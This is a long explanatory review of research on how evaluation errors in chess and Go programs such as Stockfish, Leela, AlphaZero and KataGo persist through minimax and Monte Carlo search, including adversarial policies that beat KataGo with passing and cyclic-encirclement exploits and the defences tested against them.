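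Stockfish can also adjust its evaluator during a game. The notes for version 18 say that a feature called correction history changes evaluations "based on patterns found during the search itself". In outline, it works like this:

1. The program evaluates a position with the network and then searches below it.
2. It compares the network's score with the value that came back from the search.
3. It stores the difference in a table, under a feature that many positions share, such as the arrangement of pawns.
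4. When it later evaluates another position with that feature, it adds part of the stored difference to the network's score.

Suppose the network gives White a two-pawn advantage in a blocked position, but searches keep returning values close to zero. Correction history then lowers the scores of other positions with the same pawns, and the program stops steering towards them. Such a position may be a fortress, in which the side with less material can hold out indefinitely. Stockfish's developers say that correction history and other refinements made version 18 significantly better at evaluating fortresses.

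Correction history deals with errors that many related positions share. But the search that supplies the corrections evaluates its leaves with the same network. If the network misjudges a fortress and every position the search can reach from it, the difference in step 2 will be close to zero and the program will learn no correction.

Stockfish has continued to improve with this combination. Version 18 gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 more. Version 16.1 had dropped the handwritten evaluation and added a second, smaller network for quick evaluations. Version 19 removed the smaller network, which made the program stronger in positions where that network had done badly. The developers judge changes by playing thousands of games with the complete program. This selects to some extent against the errors that matter most, because the program will lose games if the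 search keeps finding the network's mistakes, even if the network's average error is low.

Stockfish's success shows that neural networks and alpha-beta search can work well together, but it does not rule out the more specific claim that minimax carries large errors to the root. The 2020 matches compared the network with a handwritten evaluator inside the same search, which already had defences against bad evaluations. Both evaluators made errors, and the matches show that the network's did less harm in that search.

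### Stockfish and Leela against perfect play

For chess positions with up to seven pieces, endgame tables give the result of perfect play, so researchers can count mistakes without relying on another program's opinion. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela on millions of positions with three to five pieces. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The programs first chose moves from their networks alone, without a search:

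| Endgame | Result with perfect play | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | Win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Rook against pawn | Win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.50% | 3.55% |
| All endgames tested | Win | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All endgames tested | Draw | 1.67% | 1.07% |

Leela did better in most of the four-piece endgames, and Stockfish did better in the three-piece endgames and most of the five-piece endgames. The overall difference is small considering how much larger Leela's network is. When both programs then searched up to 400 positions per move in four of the test sets where Leela had the advantage, they made far fewer mistakes and the gap narrowed, but Leela stayed ahead.

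This is weak evidence that Leela's search handles errors better. A limit of 400 positions is very strict for Stockfish, which relies on searching many positions and can examine more than 500 million a second on the best hardware. Sadmine and colleagues also set both programs to a rating of 2850 Elo, the highest available in Stockfish's strength setting. That setting is designed to weaken the program, so the results may understate what Stockfish can do.

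The mistakes were clustered, whereas the simple models of pathology assume that they are spread evenly. In the endgame of queen and rook against pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of the winning positions that Stockfish got wrong, compared with 57.5% of those it got right. Clustered errors can be less harmful than independent ones if they affect all of a player's options equally, but they are more harmful if one move leads into the cluster and another avoids it.

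Search also removes most, but not all, of Leela's mistakes. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues describe a position in which two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela's network preferred the drawing move, and the search needed 12,000 simulations to change that choice.

### The same evaluator under different searches

A fairer test of the AlphaZero argument would use the same learned evaluator in both a minimax search and an averaging search. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) comes close to this. Cohen-Solal developed Athénan, a program that, like AlphaZero, learns games from self-play, but it uses a form of minimax search. Athénan won 48 gold medals in its first five appearances at the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs.

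Its search does not look ahead to a fixed depth. It repeatedly follows the line that currently looks best for both players, evaluates the positions after the last one on that line, and updates the values above with exact maxima and minima. In this way it grows a lopsided tree, much as Monte Carlo tree search does, but it never averages. Cohen-Solal tested it on 22 games, including chess, Othello and Go on a small board, with many different evaluators for each game and ten seconds per move. In the scores below, 100% would mean winning every game and −100% losing every game:

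| Search | Average score |
|---|---|
| Athénan's search, playing the most-explored move | −23.0% |
| Athénan's search, playing the highest-valued move | −34.1% |
| Alpha-beta | −54.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search with the learned evaluator | −77.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts | −93.6% |

All the scores are negative because the opponent, another copy of Athénan's search, could evaluate several positions in parallel and these versions could not. With the same evaluators, both minimax methods did much better than averaging. If minimax's tendency to pick up large errors were the dominant effect, averaging should have done better.

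The result is limited evidence about AlphaZero. The comparison left out AlphaZero's own search, which needs a policy head to suggest moves, because Athénan's networks do not have one. Without those suggestions, Monte Carlo tree search spends many of its simulations on poor moves. The evaluators also came from Athénan's training method, so they may suit a minimax search better than an averaging one. Athénan also did better in an earlier comparison of the complete systems by Cohen-Solal and Tristan Cazenave. It learned more than 30 times faster than AlphaZero and, on certain games, matched versions of AlphaZero that used 100 times as many graphics cards. AlphaZero had its policy head in that comparison, but the systems differed in training method as well as search, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

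The difference between the top two rows supports a narrower version of the 2017 argument. Both rows use the same search and differ only in how they choose the final move. The highest-valued move may rank first because of a single leaf that the program evaluated just before time ran out, whereas the most-explored move must have looked best repeatedly as the search added new positions below it. Choosing the most-explored move, which Cohen-Solal compares to a vote, improved the average score by 11 percentage points. AlphaZero chooses its moves by the same rule.

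## Does averaging in Monte Carlo tree search remove the errors?

AlphaZero values a move by the average of all the evaluations below it, and the AlphaZero paper argued that spurious errors tend to cancel in such an average. Whether they cancel depends on how the errors are spread over the positions in the tree and how the search chooses which positions to visit.

### Isolated and shared errors

The program evaluates each new position once, so one wrong score enters the average once. If the evaluator overrates one leaf by $E$, and the move above it has $N$ visits, the move's average is too high by $E/N$. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, the largest error is 2, which shifts an average over 800 visits by 0.0025. Independent errors on every position also average out, but more slowly. If their standard deviation is $s$, the average is typically wrong by $s/\sqrt{N}$.

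Averaging does not cancel an error that many positions share. Suppose half the positions below a move contain a fortress, and the value head overrates each of those positions by 0.4. The average is too high by 0.2. More visits don't help, because the value head overrates half of the new positions too.

| Error in the evaluations | 10 visits | 100 visits | 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf overrated by 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
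| Independent errors, standard deviation 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Half the positions overrated by 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

### How the search chooses what to average

MCTS visits higher-scoring positions more often, whereas the table assumes that visits don't depend on scores. Consider a player with two moves of equal policy probability. Move A leads to positions worth 0, which the evaluator scores correctly. Move B leads to positions worth −0.2, which it overrates by 0.4, so B's average score is 0.2. With the exploration factor $C$ set to 1, the selection rule gives B about 736 of the first 800 visits. The parent position's average is then 0.18, although its true value is 0 and an even split of visits would have given 0.1. After 80,000 visits, A's share is below 1%. The average therefore approaches the maximum, 0.2, and loses most of its protection against an error that affects every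 position below B.

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, call algorithms such as AlphaZero greedy for this reason. They spend most of their time below the first high-scoring position they find, and in the worst case the time needed to recover from a misleading score grows doubly exponentially with the depth of the solution. (A function such as $2^{2^d}$ passes four billion at a depth of five.)

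The policy head can also preserve an error. The search corrects an overrated move when it finds the reply that refutes it, but a reply with a low policy probability $P$ may wait a long time for its first visit. Its exploration bonus before that visit is $CP\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the position. If the favourite reply leads by $g$ over the value that the program assigns to unvisited moves, the search tries the refutation only after roughly

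$$n\approx\left(\frac{g}{CP}\right)^2$$

visits. For a lead of 0.5 and $C=1$, this is 2,500 visits when $P$ is 1%, and 250,000 when $P$ is 0.1%. Those visits must all pass through the position in question, which may itself be an unpopular branch of a much larger tree.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) found a failure in a Go program that shows both effects. In *Approximate Exploitability*, they trained their own AlphaZero agent, whose policy head alone won every game against the open-source program Pachi running 100,000 simulations. They then trained an opponent solely to beat this agent. The opponent succeeded at every search size they tried, but it took longer to find a winning method when the agent searched more.

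Its method was to avoid passing until the board was almost full. In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The failure then went as follows:

1. The agent's policy head gave passing a very low probability, so passes stayed out of the search tree until the end of the game.
2. When a pass did enter the tree, the value head scored it at 1.0, a certain win. In fact the agent would lose if the opponent passed as well.
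3. Because of the low probability for passing, the search usually ended before it could correct the score.
4. In one case the search had enough simulations to bring the average down to 0.23. By then the pass had accumulated so many visits that the agent played it anyway.

Scores run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. If the wrong evaluations were 1 and the correct ones 0, an average of 0.23 would mean that about three-quarters of the visits had already produced the correct evaluation, a loss. The rule of playing the most-visited move, which helped Athénan, is slow to react when a move's score falls.

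The loss depended on the scoring rules. Human players would have removed the opponent's dead stones, which could not escape capture, and awarded the agent the game, but most computer Go environments count every stone left on the board. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the agent had seen such positions only early in its training and had since forgotten how they end.

### Stones that should make no difference

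*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea of a small image perturbation to Go and reports errors that a change of rules cannot explain. The attack adds one or two "meaningless" stones to a position from a real game, usually deep inside territory that one player already controls. The program KataGo, using 800 simulations, checks that each stone changes the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. The attack succeeds if the target program then misjudges the winning chance by at least 50 points, or plays a move that lowers its winning chance by at least that much.

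Against the networks of four Go programs without search, up to two stones were enough in over 90% of games. Lan and colleagues then gave KataGo increasing amounts of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself:

| Simulations per move | Wrong winning chance, one stone | Wrong winning chance, up to two | Bad move, one stone | Bad move, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
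| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

Very small searches gave almost no protection, but 50 simulations gave some. With 50 simulations, errors were also harder to find: the attack had to test an average of 76,426 positions to produce a wrong estimate of the winning chance, compared with 1,016 for the network alone. The table may overstate the danger in ordinary play, because the attack had about 600,000 altered positions to choose from in each game and needed only one error to count as successful. The table also stops at 50 simulations, far fewer than the 800 that AlphaZero used in training.

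Three amateur players reviewed a sample of 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after discussion. They recognised every bad move by a network alone as a mistake, but only 70% of those made with search. In one example, KataGo with 50 simulations saved four of its own stones instead of capturing a large white group. The network gave the capturing move such a low policy probability that the search had not discovered the move's value.

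Many of the attacks worked because the policy head relied too much on where the last stone had gone. Lan and colleagues therefore averaged its output over two different orders of the same moves. Without any search, this cut the success rate of one-stone attacks on KataGo's moves from 84% to 58%, and of attacks with up to two stones from 100% to 89%. Averaging helped because reordering the moves changed the feature that caused the error. The positions that a search adds after the same misleading move may still have that feature.

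### When the two heads disagree

The policy head can also hide errors in the value head. AlphaZero's training rewards each head for its own accuracy but doesn't require the two to agree. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) looked for disagreements in three games with known solutions: tic-tac-toe, a four-by-four version of it, and Connect Four.

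In ordinary tic-tac-toe, researchers could check every legal position. The trained program played optimally against a perfect opponent, yet its value head was badly wrong on about 4% of positions, often confidently predicting a loss where the player to move could win. In some of these positions, the policy head still chose the winning move. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. The policy head's good move suggestions kept the program out of those positions, so the errors didn't show up in its results.

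Grupen and colleagues found such positions in the larger games by making the program play the move that its own search rated lowest. After 100,000 games they had 10,241 badly misjudged endgame positions in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. In the tic-tac-toe set, three separately trained networks all made large errors on the same positions, which suggests that the errors came from the training method rather than a chance flaw in one network. Averaging the networks' outputs would have left much of the error.

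Their remedy changes the training in two ways. The program sometimes chooses its move with the value head instead of the search, so the games visit positions that the value head rates highly. It also trains on a rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy of each position, picking the copy whose value differs most from the original's. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, these changes reduced the share of very large errors to 0.6%. On the difficult positions, the average squared error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in four-by-four tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. The difficult positions were chosen because ordinary AlphaZero got them wrong, which biases those two comparisons in favour of the new method.

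Their measure can also show disagreement when the search and the value head are both right. It compares the search's move probabilities with probabilities derived from the value head, in which each move has a weight of $e^{v}$ for a resulting value $v$. Since $v$ stays between −1 and 1, even a perfect value head gives the only winning move among nine a probability of just 48% when the other eight lose, while the search may rightly be certain of that move. This may partly explain why a version trained from random starting positions, with almost no very large value errors, scored worse on the measure than ordinary AlphaZero.

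### Adding a search after training

If the value errors lie in positions that training rarely reached, a new search may lead a program straight to them. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added a search to agents that had learned to play Atari games without one. For each possible first action, the search tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth in an exact copy of the game, then added the rewards along the way to the agent's value estimate for the final state. It kept the highest total, so it was a maximising search, not MCTS.

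The search had more information than the original agent, but in many games it scored lower, sometimes no better than random play. Searching just one step ahead often lowered scores the most. In the game Breakout, for example, the ball was falling to the left and the agent's original values correctly favoured moving left. After one step of search, "left" had the lowest value. That low value was right, because the agent was about to lose, but the agent greatly overrated what followed the other actions, which it had rarely tried in such situations. Across whole games of Breakout, the one-step search agreed with the original agent on only 18% of actions. In Frostbite, which has 18 possible actions, they agreed on 2%.

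Hallak and colleagues model this as an optimiser's curse with unequal errors. Values after the agent's usual action have errors with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, and values after any other action have a larger one, $\sigma_e$. Taking the best of many noisy values inflates the unusual actions more. For $A$ actions and a search $d$ steps deep, the extra inflation is approximately

$$\gamma^d\left[\sqrt{2\ln A}\,\big(\sigma_e\sqrt{d}-\sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\big)-\frac{\sigma_e-\sigma_o}{2}\right],$$

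where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, is the discount on future rewards. With $\sigma_o=1$, $\sigma_e=2$ and a two-step search, the part in brackets is 2.5 for four actions and 3.9 for 18. The corrected search subtracts the whole amount from every first action except the agent's usual one. It estimates the two error sizes from how much each action's value changes after one step of search.

With this correction, scores rose steadily with depth. A four-step search often more than doubled the original agent's score, and in BeamRider it reached about five times that score. In Asteroids, the uncorrected search did just as well. Hallak and colleagues also tried multiplying the correction by several different constants, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

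Averaging would solve part of this problem. If the errors after unusual actions were independent noise, as in the model, averaging many of them would remove most of the inflation. But the Breakout agent overrated a whole group of unfamiliar situations, and averaging would not remove that shared error. Another solution is to train the agent with the search. When Hallak and colleagues did this, scores generally improved with search depth. In Asteroids, they rose from 2,093 at one step to 17,929 at four. AlphaZero also uses a search to choose its training moves, so its value head can learn from positions that the search overrated.

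### When more simulations make the choice worse

Averaging can also create an error when every evaluation is correct. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, show this with artificial games in which one player is winning in every position. In the harshest version, a winning player has exactly one move that keeps the win, and a losing player has none that escapes the loss. The table follows from their rules when each position offers two moves. It gives the share of positions that are won for the player who made the first move:

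| Plies below the root | After the right first move | After the wrong first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

Most positions in a tree are at its deepest levels, so if a search spreads its visits evenly, the averages for the right and wrong moves become almost identical as the tree grows, even with perfect evaluations. A minimax search with perfect evaluations would choose correctly at any depth.

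Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that more search can hurt in this way when the exploration constant is extremely large, at least about 330 for a search of 100 simulations. In their experiments, the effect appeared at much lower values. They used UCT, a form of MCTS without a policy head, with imperfect evaluations drawn from the distribution of Stockfish's scores. For each setting they generated 500 games and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. In the games where a wrong move was most likely to lose, accuracy fell as the search grew, regardless of the other settings. When a wrong move lost 90% of the time, the effect appeared mainly in games with many moves and searches with a lot of exploration. When it lost half the time, the effect almost vanished.

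Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to approximate the true results of real chess positions. They estimated that in 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled, over 90% of the alternatives to a correct move changed the result. But this proportion varies between phases of a chess game, while it stays constant in the artificial games, and the study did not test whether more search makes MCTS worse in chess. The results also do not show that minimax is better in general. With the same imperfect evaluations, alpha-beta search also got worse with depth in the artificial games where the proportion was higher, whereas MCTS showed few signs of this problem in Pearl's board-splitting game, at least on boards small enough to test.

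### A game that self-play learns badly

In March 2026, Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* reported on a class of simple games that defeat AlphaZero's training method. The article was based on *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022), a study of Nim. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

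Nim has a complete solution. The player to move is losing if, when the heap sizes are written in binary, every column has an even number of ones. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine. The rule is easy for a program to calculate but hard for a neural network to learn from examples, because changing a single digit reverses the answer. A network that recognises most of a position correctly may still do no better than chance.

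Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards of increasing size. With five heaps, its value head identified the winner in about 90% of positions. With six, the figure was just over 60%, and with seven it was close to 50%, the same as guessing. The policy head did little better than random on seven heaps. Larger searches gave mixed results:

- With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the policy head gave 97.4% to a losing move. The winning move received one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in the first 4.2 million. The value head had correctly scored the favourite as lost, but it must also have scored the winning move badly, since a good score would have attracted more visits.
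- In a six-heap position, the winning move had only three visits after 1,024 simulations. It had 54% of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99% after 4.2 million, so here the search overcame the network's error.
- At the start of the seven-heap game, the value head scored every move close to zero. After 4.2 million simulations, two of the winning moves had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than the 2% that each of the 49 moves would get from an even split.

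To test whether the network was the problem, Zhou and Riis replaced it with a table with a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the table reached about 80% accuracy in choosing moves, roughly twice the network's figure, but it was no better at judging who was winning. They also trained the network on a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps, and it learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. That comparison is less informative because the best strategy in the modified game is to take one counter at a time, which makes the game easier in every respect.

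Giving the network the previous position as well as the current one seems to help. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* describes later work by Riis in which such a network can learn how to restore the balance after the opponent's last move, while a network given only the current position tends to stay near chance. This suggests that the first network's input limited what it could learn, and no amount of averaging over its outputs would overcome that limit.

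Nim is an extreme case. In chess, Leela's search usually corrects its network's errors quickly, but Zhou and Riis give one position from a game against Stockfish in which Leela ran more than a million simulations and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves. An alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost immediately.

The AlphaZero paper's argument therefore holds for isolated or independent errors, which a few hundred visits can make negligible, but not for an error shared by most of the positions below a move. More search corrects a shared error only if it reaches finished games or positions that the network scores correctly, and the network's errors can delay this by directing visits elsewhere.

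## How do weak players beat superhuman Go programs, and has training fixed it?

An error that a Go program makes in many positions does the most damage when an opponent can steer the game towards those positions. Researchers have trained programs to do this against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when they began. The attacking programs lose to human beginners but beat KataGo in almost every game, even when KataGo searches enough to outplay any human professional. KataGo's developers have since added examples of the main exploit to its training, and it now handles most known versions. But in later tests, newly trained attackers kept finding variants that worked.

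Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, call KataGo the victim and the attacking program the adversary. An adversarial policy is a player trained to exploit one particular opponent's errors rather than to play well in general. The adversary starts from an empty board and makes only legal moves, so it must reach the positions KataGo handles badly through play. Lan and colleagues instead added stones to existing positions. The adversary can run KataGo's network on any position but can't inspect its parameters. KataGo does not change during the attack.

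### Training against a single opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary through "victim-play". The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from the positions it faces on its own turns. If it also learned from KataGo's moves, it would partly learn to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's search is different too. In ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, a program treats its opponent as a copy of itself. The adversary uses a modified version, Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS), in which one simulation works like this:

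1. At its own turns, the adversary follows the usual selection rule with its own policy head.
2. At KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy head.
3. When it reaches a new position, its own value head supplies the score. The averages include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move, which are the only kind its network trains on.

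A-MCTS evaluates moves by how KataGo would actually reply. Suppose a trap fails against only one reply, and KataGo's policy head gives that reply a probability of 2%. A minimax search would score the trap as a loss because it assumes the best reply, but A-MCTS scores it as a win 98% of the time.

This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. A recursive version of A-MCTS runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, but a single move could then take about 2.5 million evaluations if the adversary uses 600 simulations and KataGo uses 4,096. Wang and colleagues therefore used the non-recursive version for most of their experiments, even when KataGo was searching.

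The adversary begins with random parameters and would lose almost every game against a strong opponent, so it trains on a curriculum of increasingly strong ones. It starts against an early version of KataGo and moves on to a later one when it wins more than half its games. After it reaches the strongest network, KataGo's search increases in stages from 2 to 131,072 visits per move, and the adversary must win 75% of its games to advance. It can also learn something from lost games, because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board. The adversary's network is small, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation of KataGo's.

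### Winning by passing

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It secured one corner of the board and scattered a few weak stones over the rest, which KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured those stones but passed instead, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules used, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. KataGo therefore scored nothing for the large areas that still had enemy stones in them, and the adversary won with the points from its corner.

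This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted that KataGo would win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.3.

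As with the agent that Timbers and colleagues beat, human scoring would have favoured KataGo, so it is tempting to dismiss this as a technicality. But KataGo had trained on these rules among others, its network receives the rules as an input, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it pass in a more human way. A better objection is that the exploit hardly works against search. At eight visits per move the adversary won 15% of games, and at 32 it could not win at all. (The recursive search raised the figure at eight visits to 88%, but at 16 visits even that won only 8%.)

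Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it still had a useful move elsewhere. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version. But the change created a new weakness, because Go has standoffs in which whoever plays first loses stones, so passing is the right move. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, where the repaired program had to play.

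### Winning by encirclement

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the repaired program, they got a different and much stronger exploit. It relies on the basic rule of capture. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The "cyclic" exploit usually proceeds as follows:

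1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly builds a second ring outside KataGo's. KataGo often plays elsewhere, because its network rates its own ring as safe.
4. The adversary fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

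In one game, KataGo searched 1,600 positions per move and estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The adversary started its bait group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. A Go expert on the research team thought even someone who had played for a few months might find the moves needed. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

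The adversary used 600 visits per move in these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Repaired | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Repaired | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits, so most of these settings are far beyond human strength. Fifty games give only a rough estimate, and the opponent's true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. Even at the lower figure, KataGo would lose most games to this opponent while spending over an hour on each move on good consumer hardware.

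Training the adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and most of that went on KataGo's own searches in the later stages of the curriculum. An earlier version that had used 7.6% won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary plays poorly against other opponents. A member of the team who was a novice at Go beat it with both colours, and the public KGS server ranked it at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games. Because KataGo beats professionals, an adversary this weak must win by exploiting specific errors in KataGo's play.

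### Why the network rates the ring as safe

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network may count some of a ring-shaped group's liberties more than once and so greatly overestimate the group's safety. To count liberties, the network has to pass information along the group from one point to the next. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network may have no way to detect that it has returned to a point already counted.

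Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in it. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and did not change the best moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The network's activity also differed clearly between the two positions in a few places around the 26th layer. Later versions that had trained on cyclic positions differed from the older version in the same places. These results link the error to the ring itself, but they do not establish that double counting is the cause.

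Wu gives a further reason in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026. A group can't be captured if it has two eyes, which are enclosed points that the opponent can't fill. Players judge whether an eye is real by looking at the points diagonally next to it, but this rule of thumb fails when a group loops back on itself. People can also get this wrong at first, but they usually learn it quickly once someone explains it. Looping groups are rare in self-play, so the network applies patterns it learned from ordinary groups, even though those patterns don't hold for loops.

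### What more search can do

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but this alone doesn't show that search corrects KataGo's mistake. A KataGo that searches more is also harder for the adversary to predict, and it may simply form fewer rings. To separate these possibilities, the team's Go expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more search in those positions:

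| KataGo's visits | Positions with a correct first choice |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Enough search corrects the error. The value head tends to overrate the ring until shortly before the capture, so the search has to follow a line far enough to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly, and the adversary can make that line longer.

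The adversary in those ten games had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary, which had trained against up to 131,072 visits, set deeper traps. In a sample of 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the adversary captured the ring. In 25 wins by the earlier adversary against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the average was 6.4. If a search has to consider five plausible moves at every turn, looking two moves further means considering 25 times as many lines. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

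The reported win rates may also understate how often the adversary could win. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, but in five of them it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake because its search modelled KataGo as replying without searching. With the recursive search, the adversary found the right move in all five positions, although one of them required it to simulate KataGo with 100,000 visits. Had it won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

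### Other programs and human players

The same adversary also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the other programs' replies.

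People can use the exploit far more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on the KGS Go server at the time. In one of those wins, the bot started with nine extra stones, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

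These games show that the weakness extends beyond one set of parameters. A person who sets up a ring by hand does not reproduce an exact sequence of moves or pattern of stones, yet the programs still misjudge the result. Attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, usually require a precisely calculated perturbation. The details of the attack still matter to an automated adversary. For example, the passing adversary became so specialised in beating the latest KataGo network that its win rate against an earlier, weaker one fell to about 22%.

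### The first repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 with a small amount of adversarial training. Wu spent several hours choosing positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from them. By May 2023, the original adversary was winning only 6% of games against KataGo without search, and it lost every test game when KataGo searched as few as 32 positions per move.

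Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the newer networks. This took about half as much computing power as the original training and raised its win rate back to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. The new attack was still cyclic, but it placed the ring at the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Against the old KataGo network, the retrained adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 56%.

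The defence had made KataGo harder to attack, since the same effort had achieved much more against the old version. Wang and colleagues thought much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical to find.

### Three stronger defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that possibility along with two other defences. Go should be one of the easier domains to defend, because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker has a limited choice of moves, playing well against an attacker doesn't conflict with playing well in general, and people can explain the cyclic attack to a novice. By the paper's definition, a robust program should avoid game-losing blunders that a person would not make, require a lot of compute to train an adversary against, and be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

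They attacked every defended program with new adversaries, which trained by the same method as before:

| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits | New adversary's win rate | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% | Gift |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% | Cyclic |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% | Cyclic |
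| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% | Cyclic |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 4% | Cyclic (same adversary) |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | Cyclic (another adversary) |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Cyclic |

**Hand-made positions.** The first three rows concern KataGo's official networks, which had more than twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network. As players found new versions of the attack, the developers added hand-made positions to the training, until a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started from them. The best cyclic attack on the May 2024 network surrounds a larger, more elongated ring. Tseng and colleagues report that retraining the original adversary against this kind of defence took 8% of the compute used for the defence.

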